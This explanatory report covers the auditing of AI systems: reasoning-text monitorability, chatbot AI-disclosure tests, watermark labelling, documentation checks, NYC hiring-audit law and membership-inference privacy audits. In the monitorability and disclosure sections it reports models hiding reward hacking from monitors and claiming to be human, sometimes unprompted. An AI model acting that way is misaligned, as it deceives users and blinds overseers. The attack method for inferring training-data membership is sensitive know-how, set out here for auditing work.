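Korbak and colleagues want developers to test monitorability regularly, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability weakens during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office. Developers' voluntary disclosures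 are incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators, covering the quality of the reasoning text and how much it helps a monitor, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

In its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, other things being equal, avoid training reasoning text to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought.

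Good evidence supports the advice on training. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that put direct training pressure on the reasoning text. The researchers tracked reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% while words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so a monitor that counted those words would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run without the pressure, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

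Some training may help, however. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to keep as much information as possible about the coming output in their reasoning text. This substantially restored monitorability where earlier training had damaged it, and improved it in undamaged models. The result weakens the case for avoiding all training on the reasoning text, but it does not solve the lender's problem, because text that contains everything about the output can still omit that an applicant's sex was one of the output's causes.

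Several doubts about relying on reasoning text come from people who want to preserve it. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning. They and the Frontier Model Forum accept that supervising the reasoning directly might one day make models safer, even if it also made them somewhat harder to monitor. Pachocki hopes to combine the text with monitors that read a model's internal activity. The need for alternatives is growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report.

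Developers may also withhold reasoning text from people it might help in order to preserve it for monitoring. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model partly so that public scrutiny would not create pressure to clean it up, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend disclosure for the same reason. Korbak and colleagues take no position on disclosure. A lender whose vendor withholds the reasoning text sees only the model's answer and the reasons stated in it. The lender can still run the hint test on those, and change details of real applications to see whether the recommendation changes, but it has to rely on the vendor's own measurements of the reasoning text.

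## Checking that disclosures and documentation stay accurate

A lender whose vendor withholds a model's reasoning text has to rely on what the vendor publishes about the model, and the lender's customers have to rely on what the lender tells them. Outsiders can test three such claims while a system is in use: that it says it is an AI, that its output is marked as AI-generated, and that its documentation describes the version now running.

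| Claim | What the tester samples | What counts as a pass | What can make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system says it is an AI | Questions real users would ask, in the role the system plays | The reply says plainly that it is an AI | Too few phrasings, or a test without the operator's instructions |
| Its output carries a mark | Generated files, before and after editing and reposting | A detector finds the mark, or a platform displays a label | Testing only fresh, unedited files |
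| Its documentation is accurate | Individual statements in the documents | The statement is true of the running version | Counting statements without checking them |

### Asking a system whether it is an AI

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot called Sam to its website. A customer who wrongly thinks Sam is a person may trust its advice too much or tell it things she would rather keep private. If she asks what Sam is, it should answer truthfully. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute released in June, measures how often language models do so.

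To find realistic situations, the researchers asked 503 people in the UK when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 63% had been unsure, mostly with customer service. Scams and fake dating profiles were rare in the survey, so the researchers added cases from Reddit. They then described such situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This produced 3,152 typed or spoken responses in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

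Only 31% of the responses were direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?" Others were less direct, such as asking whether the speaker was married or suggesting a video call, and 37% did not explicitly probe. The main results cover only the direct questions, because a model that doesn't answer those truthfully fails a minimum standard. So the results leave out the approaches that most participants would have taken.

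In each test, the model receives a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which gives it a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The prompt says nothing about whether to reveal that it is an AI. A grader, itself a language model, then sorts the reply to the user's question into one of three groups: an explicit disclosure, an evasive answer, or a claim to be human. Only the first counts as a pass:

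disclosure rate = explicit disclosures / all replies

Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across the 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across the six speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest text rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 66% and 52%. Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. OpenAI's text models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. If the lender moved Sam from one OpenAI model to another, the rate could change by more than 70 points, so the lender would need to repeat the test.

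The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Differences between questions accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for differences between models. Language accounted for only 1% to 3%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time on a substantial minority of questions. If the lender always tests Sam with the same sentence, the results may reflect that wording more than Sam's general behaviour. Having another language model write the questions doesn't fully solve this, because the researchers found that machine-written questions were much more alike than human-written ones.

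The operator's instructions can matter even more. The researchers took the three best models in each medium and varied the system prompt. The models disclosed being AI in 75% to 91% of conversations when given no role, 52% to 78% when given a role, and 3% to 27% when given a role and told "Never say you are AI". Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5% with that instruction. Using a small set of machine-written English questions, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Disclosure by Design* that instructions could suppress disclosure in speech.

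Models may also hide that they are AI without being told to. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models on agentic tasks. All eight hid that they were AI when an operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it.

The lender should therefore test Sam with the complete prompt it uses on the website, and test again whenever someone edits that prompt. A marketing team that adds "always stay in character" could lower the disclosure rate without changing the model. Some test conversations should be long, because in RealityTest, disclosure rates after 20 turns rose in some scenarios and fell in others, even for the same model.

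These rates come from models in simulated roles, so they do not measure how many live chatbots break disclosure rules. A company might display a notice above the chat window, which would inform customers even if the chatbot's answers were evasive. Customers on the phone would not see that notice, so the lender should check the notice and the answers separately. The situations also came mainly from people in the UK, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other four languages.

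### Following a mark from the generator to the viewer

Suppose the lender also uses an AI image generator to make an advertisement. The generator may add metadata, a record in the file of how the image was made. Many companies use a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator may also add a watermark, a pattern in the image itself that people cannot see but software can detect. Viewers learn that AI made the image only if a platform finds the metadata or watermark and displays a label, or if they run the image through a detector themselves.

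A mark can get lost at any stage. Suppose a generator marks 95% of its images, 80% of those marks survive editing and uploading, and the platform reads and displays 70% of the marks that remain. Viewers will see labels on about 53% of the images (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70). Testing each stage separately shows where marks are being lost and which company has to fix the problem.

Indicator, an online publication, tested the whole labelling process in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

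Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second test, in March 2026, that used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what the journalist posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the two tests used different sets of content, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

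Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, explains that Meta recorded the AI origin of its images in one metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A test that only checked whether Meta's files contained a mark would have passed them, although most people who saw those images on other platforms would have seen no label.

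The EU's marking duty calls for more than the presence of a mark. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes it, requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. Interoperability was missing between Meta and the other platforms. A robustness test has to include the changes people ordinarily make to a file before sharing it.

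Cropping is one of the most common edits that can remove a watermark. If the lender's marketing team crops its advertisement to a square, it may cut off the watermark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification site of the European Broadcasting Union, cites a July test in which Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping could remove it. The EBU's staff also photographed a screen showing an image made with Google's AI, and Google's detector failed to recognise the photograph. Strong compression can also weaken a watermark, and reposting can remove metadata entirely.

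A tester can measure these losses by running the detector on each original and then on cropped, compressed, screenshotted and reposted copies. The sample should also include genuine photographs, because otherwise a detector that called everything AI-generated would get a perfect score. Testers should report a negative result as "no mark found", not as proof that a person made the image, because Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's detectors look for marks from their own companies' tools, and OpenAI's misses images from before the company adopted its current watermark. Nvidia's video detector looks for statistical traces of generation instead of a mark, but the EBU's staff had mixed results with the demonstration version.

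The EU rules and a similar California law began to apply on 2 August 2026. Ten days later, Indicator published *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, for which its journalists and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

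A missing detector in August looks like a breach of the California law but not necessarily of EU law. The journalists chose companies large enough for the California law to cover, and that law requires a detector. In the EU, only the 82 signatories of the relevant part of a voluntary code had agreed to build one, and providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. The failures of existing detectors are more worrying, because a company that offers an unreliable one may appear to comply while viewers learn little from it.

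### Comparing documentation with the running version

The lender's own documentation still omits the loans from the comparison website and the product team's use of the scores to set interest rates. To find such errors, an auditor can turn the documentation into a list of separate statements and check each one against records from the live system:

completeness = required facts disclosed / all required facts

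accuracy = disclosed facts still true / required facts disclosed

If the lender should disclose 40 facts, has disclosed 32, and 24 of those are still correct, its documentation is 80% complete and 75% accurate, so it gives readers correct information on only 60% of the facts they should have. These percentages count a serious error the same as a minor one, so the auditor should report separately on the most important facts, such as what the lender uses the score for.

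Most of the evidence needed to check documentation is in routine records. The training files show which loans went into the model, and the decision log shows which version scored each applicant. A list of the programs that request scores would show that the pricing team was using them. Without access to such records, outsiders can usually measure how complete the documentation is, but not whether it is accurate.

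The Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly measures how complete disclosures are. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators now cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and the rest cover how people use it and with what effects.

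| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' own reports on six | Revised 100 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but each edition used a different method. In 2024 the original questions stayed the same, but companies were asked to write reports, which let them publish information they had previously kept private. They released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in disclosure, though the new method prompted much of it.

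The 2025 drop in the average score is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers updated the indicators and made several of them stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. The list of companies also changed. The scores that Wan and colleagues report imply that the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22, and that the 2025 average would have been about 49 without them. Adding these four could therefore account for nearly half of the apparent drop, although other companies left the index, which also affects the comparison.

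Changes at individual companies are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it submitted a report in 2024 and not in 2025, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two to six points, which stricter questions might explain. The clearest evidence of reduced openness is when a company stops publishing facts it used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The headline of Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) is right about some companies, but the change in average score does not reliably measure how far the industry has moved.

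The scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model each score is based on, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, and a good score for an old model doesn't show that its successor's documentation is complete.

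Three of the 2025 indicators concern whether documentation keeps up with a changing model. A developer meets them by publishing a protocol for naming and retiring versions, a log of changes, and the quantization of the model it serves to customers. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save computing power, and it can alter the model's answers. These disclosures are useful, but a published log can still leave out a change. The lender could check its vendor's log by sending the vendor's model the same test questions every week and looking for shifts in its answers when the log records no update.

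### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses one has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent the notice by email. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, since it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies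 with identical software could decide differently, and an outsider can't check either decision. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many others are breaking the law.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their results. It requires publication but sets no limit on how biased a tool can be. An employer that publishes an unfavourable result may give someone evidence for a discrimination case under other laws, and that case could cost the employer far more than the maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for not publishing.

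Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no central collection. They also found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

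Only 13 of the 25 audit reports found from 2023 had a counterpart in 2024, although the law bars employers from using a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or moved the report. Even where both years were available, the reports had no version numbers, so if women's results improved, readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or different people had applied. Some 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

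An audit might not describe the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. When there was too little real data, auditors could use test data, which in at least one case consisted of randomly generated scores for made-up applicants. Such a report can meet the publication requirement and still give a job seeker no information about how the tool treats people like her.

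Missing data can also change the result. The audits compare groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Now suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the possible range for a group's selection rate as:

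selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

If all 20 were women, the rate for women would be between 40/120 and 60/120, depending on how many of them the tool selected. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1.00. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The published ratios are therefore much less certain than they look, but this does not show that most of the tools were biased.

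The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

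The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits, so they were unlikely to make up for this. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

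A state audit in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The higher count could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and only a check of what they actually run could show which.

### When published information is more than paperwork

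The Comptroller's staff found the 17 potential violations by examining audits that employers had already posted. Gerchick and colleagues likewise used the employers' own figures to show how much missing data could matter. The New York disclosures were poor, but they made both checks possible. The city's larger failure was that its own reviewers did not examine them closely enough.

A disclosure is useful in this way only if it is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. The lender's customers learn almost nothing from "We update our model regularly", but an auditor can check three facts in "Version 14, trained on loans from January 2021 to March 2026, in use since 2 April". By this standard, many developers' disclosures are weak even when they are long. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.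 No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score might partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

People who download a model can run their own tests on a version that the developer cannot quietly change, but the download doesn't show them how the model was made. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers of downloadable models also differ greatly in what they disclose. In the 2025 index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30.

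Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require companies to file each audit with a public authority, keep old audits available, and state the tool's version, its date of first use and the period its data covers. The lender could voluntarily apply the same rules to its model documentation. Its software could fill in the version number and training dates whenever it builds a new model, which would have revealed the loans from the comparison website. The lender would need a separate check of who was requesting scores and why to find out that the product team had begun using the score to set interest rates.

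## Measuring how much personal data a model leaks

The lender's documentation might also state that nobody can use its scoring model to find out who has borrowed from it. Routine records can confirm a version number or a training date, but not this claim. To check it, a tester has to attack the model and count how often the attack works. The lender has to choose the attack, the highest success rate it will accept, and how often to repeat the test.

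### How a membership attack works

Membership inference relies on models fitting the records they learned from slightly better than similar records they did not. Suppose a tester knows a woman's financial details, knows that she repaid a loan somewhere, and wants to find out whether this lender made it:

1. The tester enters her details and notes the probability of repayment that the model gives, say 0.98.
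2. The tester converts this into a loss, −ln(0.98) = 0.02. A lower loss means a better fit.
3. The tester works out her loss under a reference model that learned from other people's loans, because a very safe borrower gets a low loss from any good model.
4. If the lender's model fits her better than the reference model by more than a set margin, the tester guesses that she was in the training data.

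To measure leakage, the tester repeats this for many people whose membership is known. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

Overall accuracy would hide much of the risk. If an attack flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, it classifies 54.5% of the 2,000 people correctly, barely better than a coin toss. But 100 of the 110 people it flags did borrow from the lender. Researchers therefore usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), this measure also fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard for singling people out and recent guidance from the UK's data protection regulator.

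The danger also depends on whom the attacker tests. With the same two rates, an attacker who tested 1,000 borrowers and 100,000 people who had never borrowed would correctly flag 100 borrowers and wrongly flag 1,000 of the others. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person is a borrower learns much more from a positive result than one who tests a whole city.

### What an attack proves about differential privacy

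Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can do. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence on each training step and adding random noise. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is negligible, including the woman's record can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely at an epsilon of 2, and about 3,000 times as likely at an epsilon of 8.

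A successful attack puts a lower bound on epsilon. Let S be all the models for which the tester would guess that she was a member. If her record was in the data, the chance that training produces one of these models is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) for her. If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition and rearranging gives:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

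With a true positive rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, epsilon is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. An epsilon of 1 would limit the true positive rate to 2.7% at the same false positive rate, so if the developer had promised an epsilon of 1, the promise would be false.

An attack can also succeed by ruling people out, which gives a second bound, ln[(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)]. Here it is only about 0.1. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger of the two bounds. It audits leaks of personal data from a language model's prompt rather than its training data, but the arithmetic is the same.

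Both rates are estimates, so an auditor has to allow for chance. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) does this by replacing each measured error rate with its highest plausible value. Suppose the lender trains its model 1,000 times with the woman's record and 1,000 times without it, and the attack flags her in 100 of the trainings with her record and 10 of those without it. With 95% confidence limits, the true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, which reduces the bound from 2.3 to 1.5. With only 100 trainings of each kind, the same two rates would not show any leakage.

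### Why a low result does not prove safety

A model that resists one attack may still leak personal data to a stronger one. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran two attacks on language models trained with an epsilon of 8. The weaker attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 51% to 55% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The stronger one did so 73% to 78% of the time. A lender that had run only the weaker attack would have concluded that its model leaked almost nothing.

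The choice of records matters as much as the choice of attack. Choi and colleagues point out that tests on typical records can badly underestimate the risk to an unusual one. The lender should therefore test records like those of its few very unusual borrowers, who could be easy to identify even if an attack on 1,000 ordinary customers finds nothing.

### Three ways to run an audit

The designs differ mainly in how much control the auditor has over training.

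| Design | What the auditor does | Can it test a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Many training runs | Trains the model repeatedly, with and without a chosen record | No, it tests the training method on new copies |
| One training run | Tosses a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, then trains once | Only if someone planted canaries before training |
| No training run | Compares known members with known non-members | Yes, if the two groups are similar enough |

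Repeated training gives the most direct evidence but is practical only for small models. Michel and colleagues trained a simple image classifier in 1,900 rounds for each audit. Training a large language model just once can take thousands of days of processor time.

With canaries, an auditor needs only one training run. The lender could invent 200 borrowers and add about half of them to its data at random, and the auditor would later guess which ones it added. The audit counts correct guesses rather than treating the canaries as 200 separate trainings, because they all share one model. If epsilon is 1 and δ is negligible, each guess has at most an e/(1 + e) chance of being right, or about 73%. An auditor who made 100 guesses and got 90 right could confidently reject a claim that epsilon was 1.

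Neither design helps an outsider auditing a model that is already on the market and contains no canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. The paper compares audits with canaries to randomised medical trials, and its own method to an observational study, in which researchers must work with groups that may differ from the start.

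### Auditing without access to training

Suppose an outsider knows some people who borrowed from the lender in 2024, and some who first applied in 2026. The later group includes more young people from the price-comparison website. Anyone could often guess a person's group from age alone, without using the lender's model. An audit that ignored this would mistake information already in the applicants' details for a leak from the model.

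The zero-run method first measures this difference between the groups. A separate classifier, which has no access to the audited model, estimates π(x), the probability that a record with details x is a member. The evidence then splits into two parts:

log-odds of membership = ln[π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + evidence from the model

If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the second part to epsilon. The simplest correction is to subtract the first part's largest value across all records from the bound. If π(x) ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the auditor subtracts ln 4, or about 1.39, which can hide a real finding.

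A finer correction treats each record separately, randomly discarding guesses that were easy to make from the details alone. In the version Cebere and colleagues used in their experiments, a correct guess always counts if π(x) is 0.5. It counts with probability 0.25 if π(x) is 0.8, and with probability 0.01 if π(x) is 0.99.

They report leakage as μ, from a related definition called Gaussian differential privacy. Under this definition, detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A μ of 0 means no leakage. A μ of 1.35 allows an attack to catch 75% of members with a false positive rate of 25%.

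One experiment trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and used machine-written passages as the non-members. The ranges below come from six ways of estimating π(x).

| Passes through the training data | Lower bound on μ, corrected | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

Without the correction, the audit would have overstated the leakage it could prove by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. The corrected figures still show leakage growing as the model repeats its training data. At a μ of 0.67, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify about 5% of the records used in training.

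In a second experiment, on image classifiers, the corrected bound was between 0.43 and 0.65 for three training methods that adjusted millions of parameters. It was below 0.09 when only a small final layer was trained on the images.

Sometimes the members and non-members differ too much for any correction to work. Cebere and colleagues examined an earlier comparison of emails from the energy company Enron, used as members, with spam, used as non-members. A classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the text alone, and the corrected bound was zero, which does not show whether the model leaks. Even a dataset's official test set can be unsuitable. In a collection of wildlife photographs, near-identical frames of the same animal can appear among both the members and the non-members, which can hide real memorisation.

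The method's main weakness is that nobody can prove the estimate of π(x) is good enough. If the classifier misses a difference between the groups, the audit attributes that difference to the model. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the estimates so that critics can look for missed differences. They tested only models they had trained themselves, so it is not yet known what the method can find in a commercial system.

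### Canaries that reveal more leakage

A developer who can plant canaries has to choose what they look like. If a canary looks like an ordinary record, it is hard to tell whether the model memorised it, because the model would have fitted it well even without training on it. A string of random characters is distinctive, but a model with limited capacity may not memorise it.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google Research paper, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write realistic office emails, but raised its temperature to make unlikely words more common. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 of the generated emails mixed in as canaries, and kept another 3,000 out for comparison. In the main tests, which repeated each canary ten times, the attack identified the highest-temperature canaries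 perfectly.

Those tests exaggerate the risk to a real person, whose record might appear only once, because they repeated the canaries until they made up 6.4% of the training data. A more telling test on a smaller model included each canary once and used differentially private training with very little noise. Only the new canaries showed a μ above 1.35, the level that Mitchell and colleagues treat as concerning, so an audit with any of the older types would have passed the model.

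The formal guarantee for that smaller model was a μ of about 13,000, or roughly 570 under less pessimistic assumptions. Both values are far too high to guarantee any protection. The audit gives a lower bound on leakage and the formal guarantee gives an upper bound, so when the two are this far apart, the true risk remains largely unknown.

The paper also tests the common workaround of keeping the model private and releasing only artificial data that it has written. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on them, and attacked the second model. They could still identify many of the original canaries and complete the text of some, though less often than with direct access to the first model. If the lender shared artificial applicant letters with a vendor, it would therefore need to audit those letters too.

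### Auditing pretraining and fine-tuning together

A vendor pretrained the lender's language model on web text that included personal data, and the lender might then fine-tune it on applicants' letters. If only the fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee doesn't cover a letter that an applicant had also posted on a public forum and that the vendor had collected for pretraining.

Marek and colleagues studied how the two stages interact, using open models whose pretraining data is public. The table shows how often their stronger attack ranked a member of the fine-tuning data above a non-member, averaged over four fine-tuning methods. The last column gives the highest average rate the guarantee permits, which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if δ is negligible.

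| Fine-tuning | Data similar to pretraining data | Data unlike pretraining data | Highest rate permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| ε = 8 | 78% | 73% | 99.97% |
| ε = 0.1 | 64% | 61% | 52.5% |

They conclude that data resembling the pretraining text is at greater risk, even if the model has never processed it. The averages support this only weakly. At an epsilon of 8, the gap between similar and dissimilar data is five points. The gap reverses for the method that trains only the model's output layer, where the attack succeeded 70% of the time on similar data and 87% on dissimilar data.

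The bottom row has a bigger problem. Both results are well above what an epsilon of 0.1 allows, so something other than permitted leakage must have raised them. The members and non-members may have differed from the start, the private training may have contained an error, or the search for the best attack settings may have inflated the scores. The same cause could also have affected the results at an epsilon of 8, where the guarantee is too loose for the problem to show. The comparison between the weak and strong attacks is therefore less clear-cut, but it still shows that the choice of attack can change the conclusion.

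Marek and colleagues propose auditing the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the two together, then checking whether fine-tuning has changed the exposure of the pretraining data. They found that most fine-tuning methods had little effect on this exposure, and the fine-tuned model could usually still reproduce more than 460 of the pretraining passages they tested. Prefix tuning reduced this to about 430 at the strictest privacy setting. The lender therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove personal data that its vendor's model has memorised.

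### How retraining uses up a privacy guarantee

An epsilon of 2 covers only one training run. If the lender trains four versions on the same records, each with an epsilon of 2, basic composition guarantees only an epsilon of 8 against someone who can use all four. Each version can multiply the odds that a person was in the data by up to e², so four can multiply them by up to e⁸. The δ values also add up.

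The lender trains its model on five years of loans, according to its documentation. With quarterly retraining, one borrower's record could be used to train 20 versions, and the total guarantee would be 40, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. Withdrawing old versions doesn't reset the total, because someone may have saved those versions' answers.

The sum is a worst case, and more careful accounting often gives a lower figure. In Gaussian differential privacy, for example, the squares of the μ values add up, so four versions with a μ of 1 have a combined μ of 2 instead of 4. The guarantee still weakens with every version, but more slowly.

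Using different records in each phase of training avoids the problem. Michel and colleagues split their data this way, which kept epsilon at 8 for the whole sequence. The lender could do the same by updating its existing model with only the latest quarter's loans. But a customer who borrowed in three quarters would have records in three phases, and her total epsilon would be three times the epsilon for one phase.

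### What two versions reveal together

Composition gives an upper limit on what several versions reveal. Michel and colleagues studied how much of that an attacker can obtain in practice, beginning with averages. Suppose the lender publishes the average debt of all its borrowers each quarter, and 10 new people borrow every quarter. If the average is $20,000 after four quarters and $21,000 after five, the newest group's average must be:

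5 × $21,000 − 4 × $20,000 = $25,000

A heavily indebted newcomer stands out far more among 10 people than among 50. Someone who saw only the latest average would have to find her among all 50, which would get harder every quarter. Michel and colleagues proved that finding her does not get harder for someone who also has the earlier average.

Much the same happens with trained models. An attacker who has the parameters of two versions can use the change between them to estimate what the new records had in common. With only query access, an attacker can still check how much the loss on one person's record fell between versions. If it dropped from 0.22 to 0.02 in the spring update while the losses on similar people's records barely changed, her record was probably added in that update.

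The researchers tested this on image classifiers trained with an epsilon of 8 and released in 2, 5 or 10 versions. In every case, their comparison attack gave a higher lower bound on epsilon than an attack on the final version alone. It was also the only attack whose bound stayed above zero as the number of releases grew. It needed the models' parameters, and it did less well without knowing the date when the record might have been added. In the lender's case, a former partner might well know when someone took out a loan.

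The lender should therefore audit its model versions together, because separate audits could each find very little and miss leaks that a comparison would reveal. It could invent borrowers, toss a coin once for each to decide whether to include them in every quarter's training data, and then run an attack that uses all the versions.

A longer series of model versions can also show when a record was added to the training data and when it was removed. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, updated a small language model 80 times, removing one record at update 36 and restoring it at update 70. Simple attacks got the dates badly wrong. An attack that examined each version separately put the record's return at update 46, and one that compared neighbouring versions put it at update 40.

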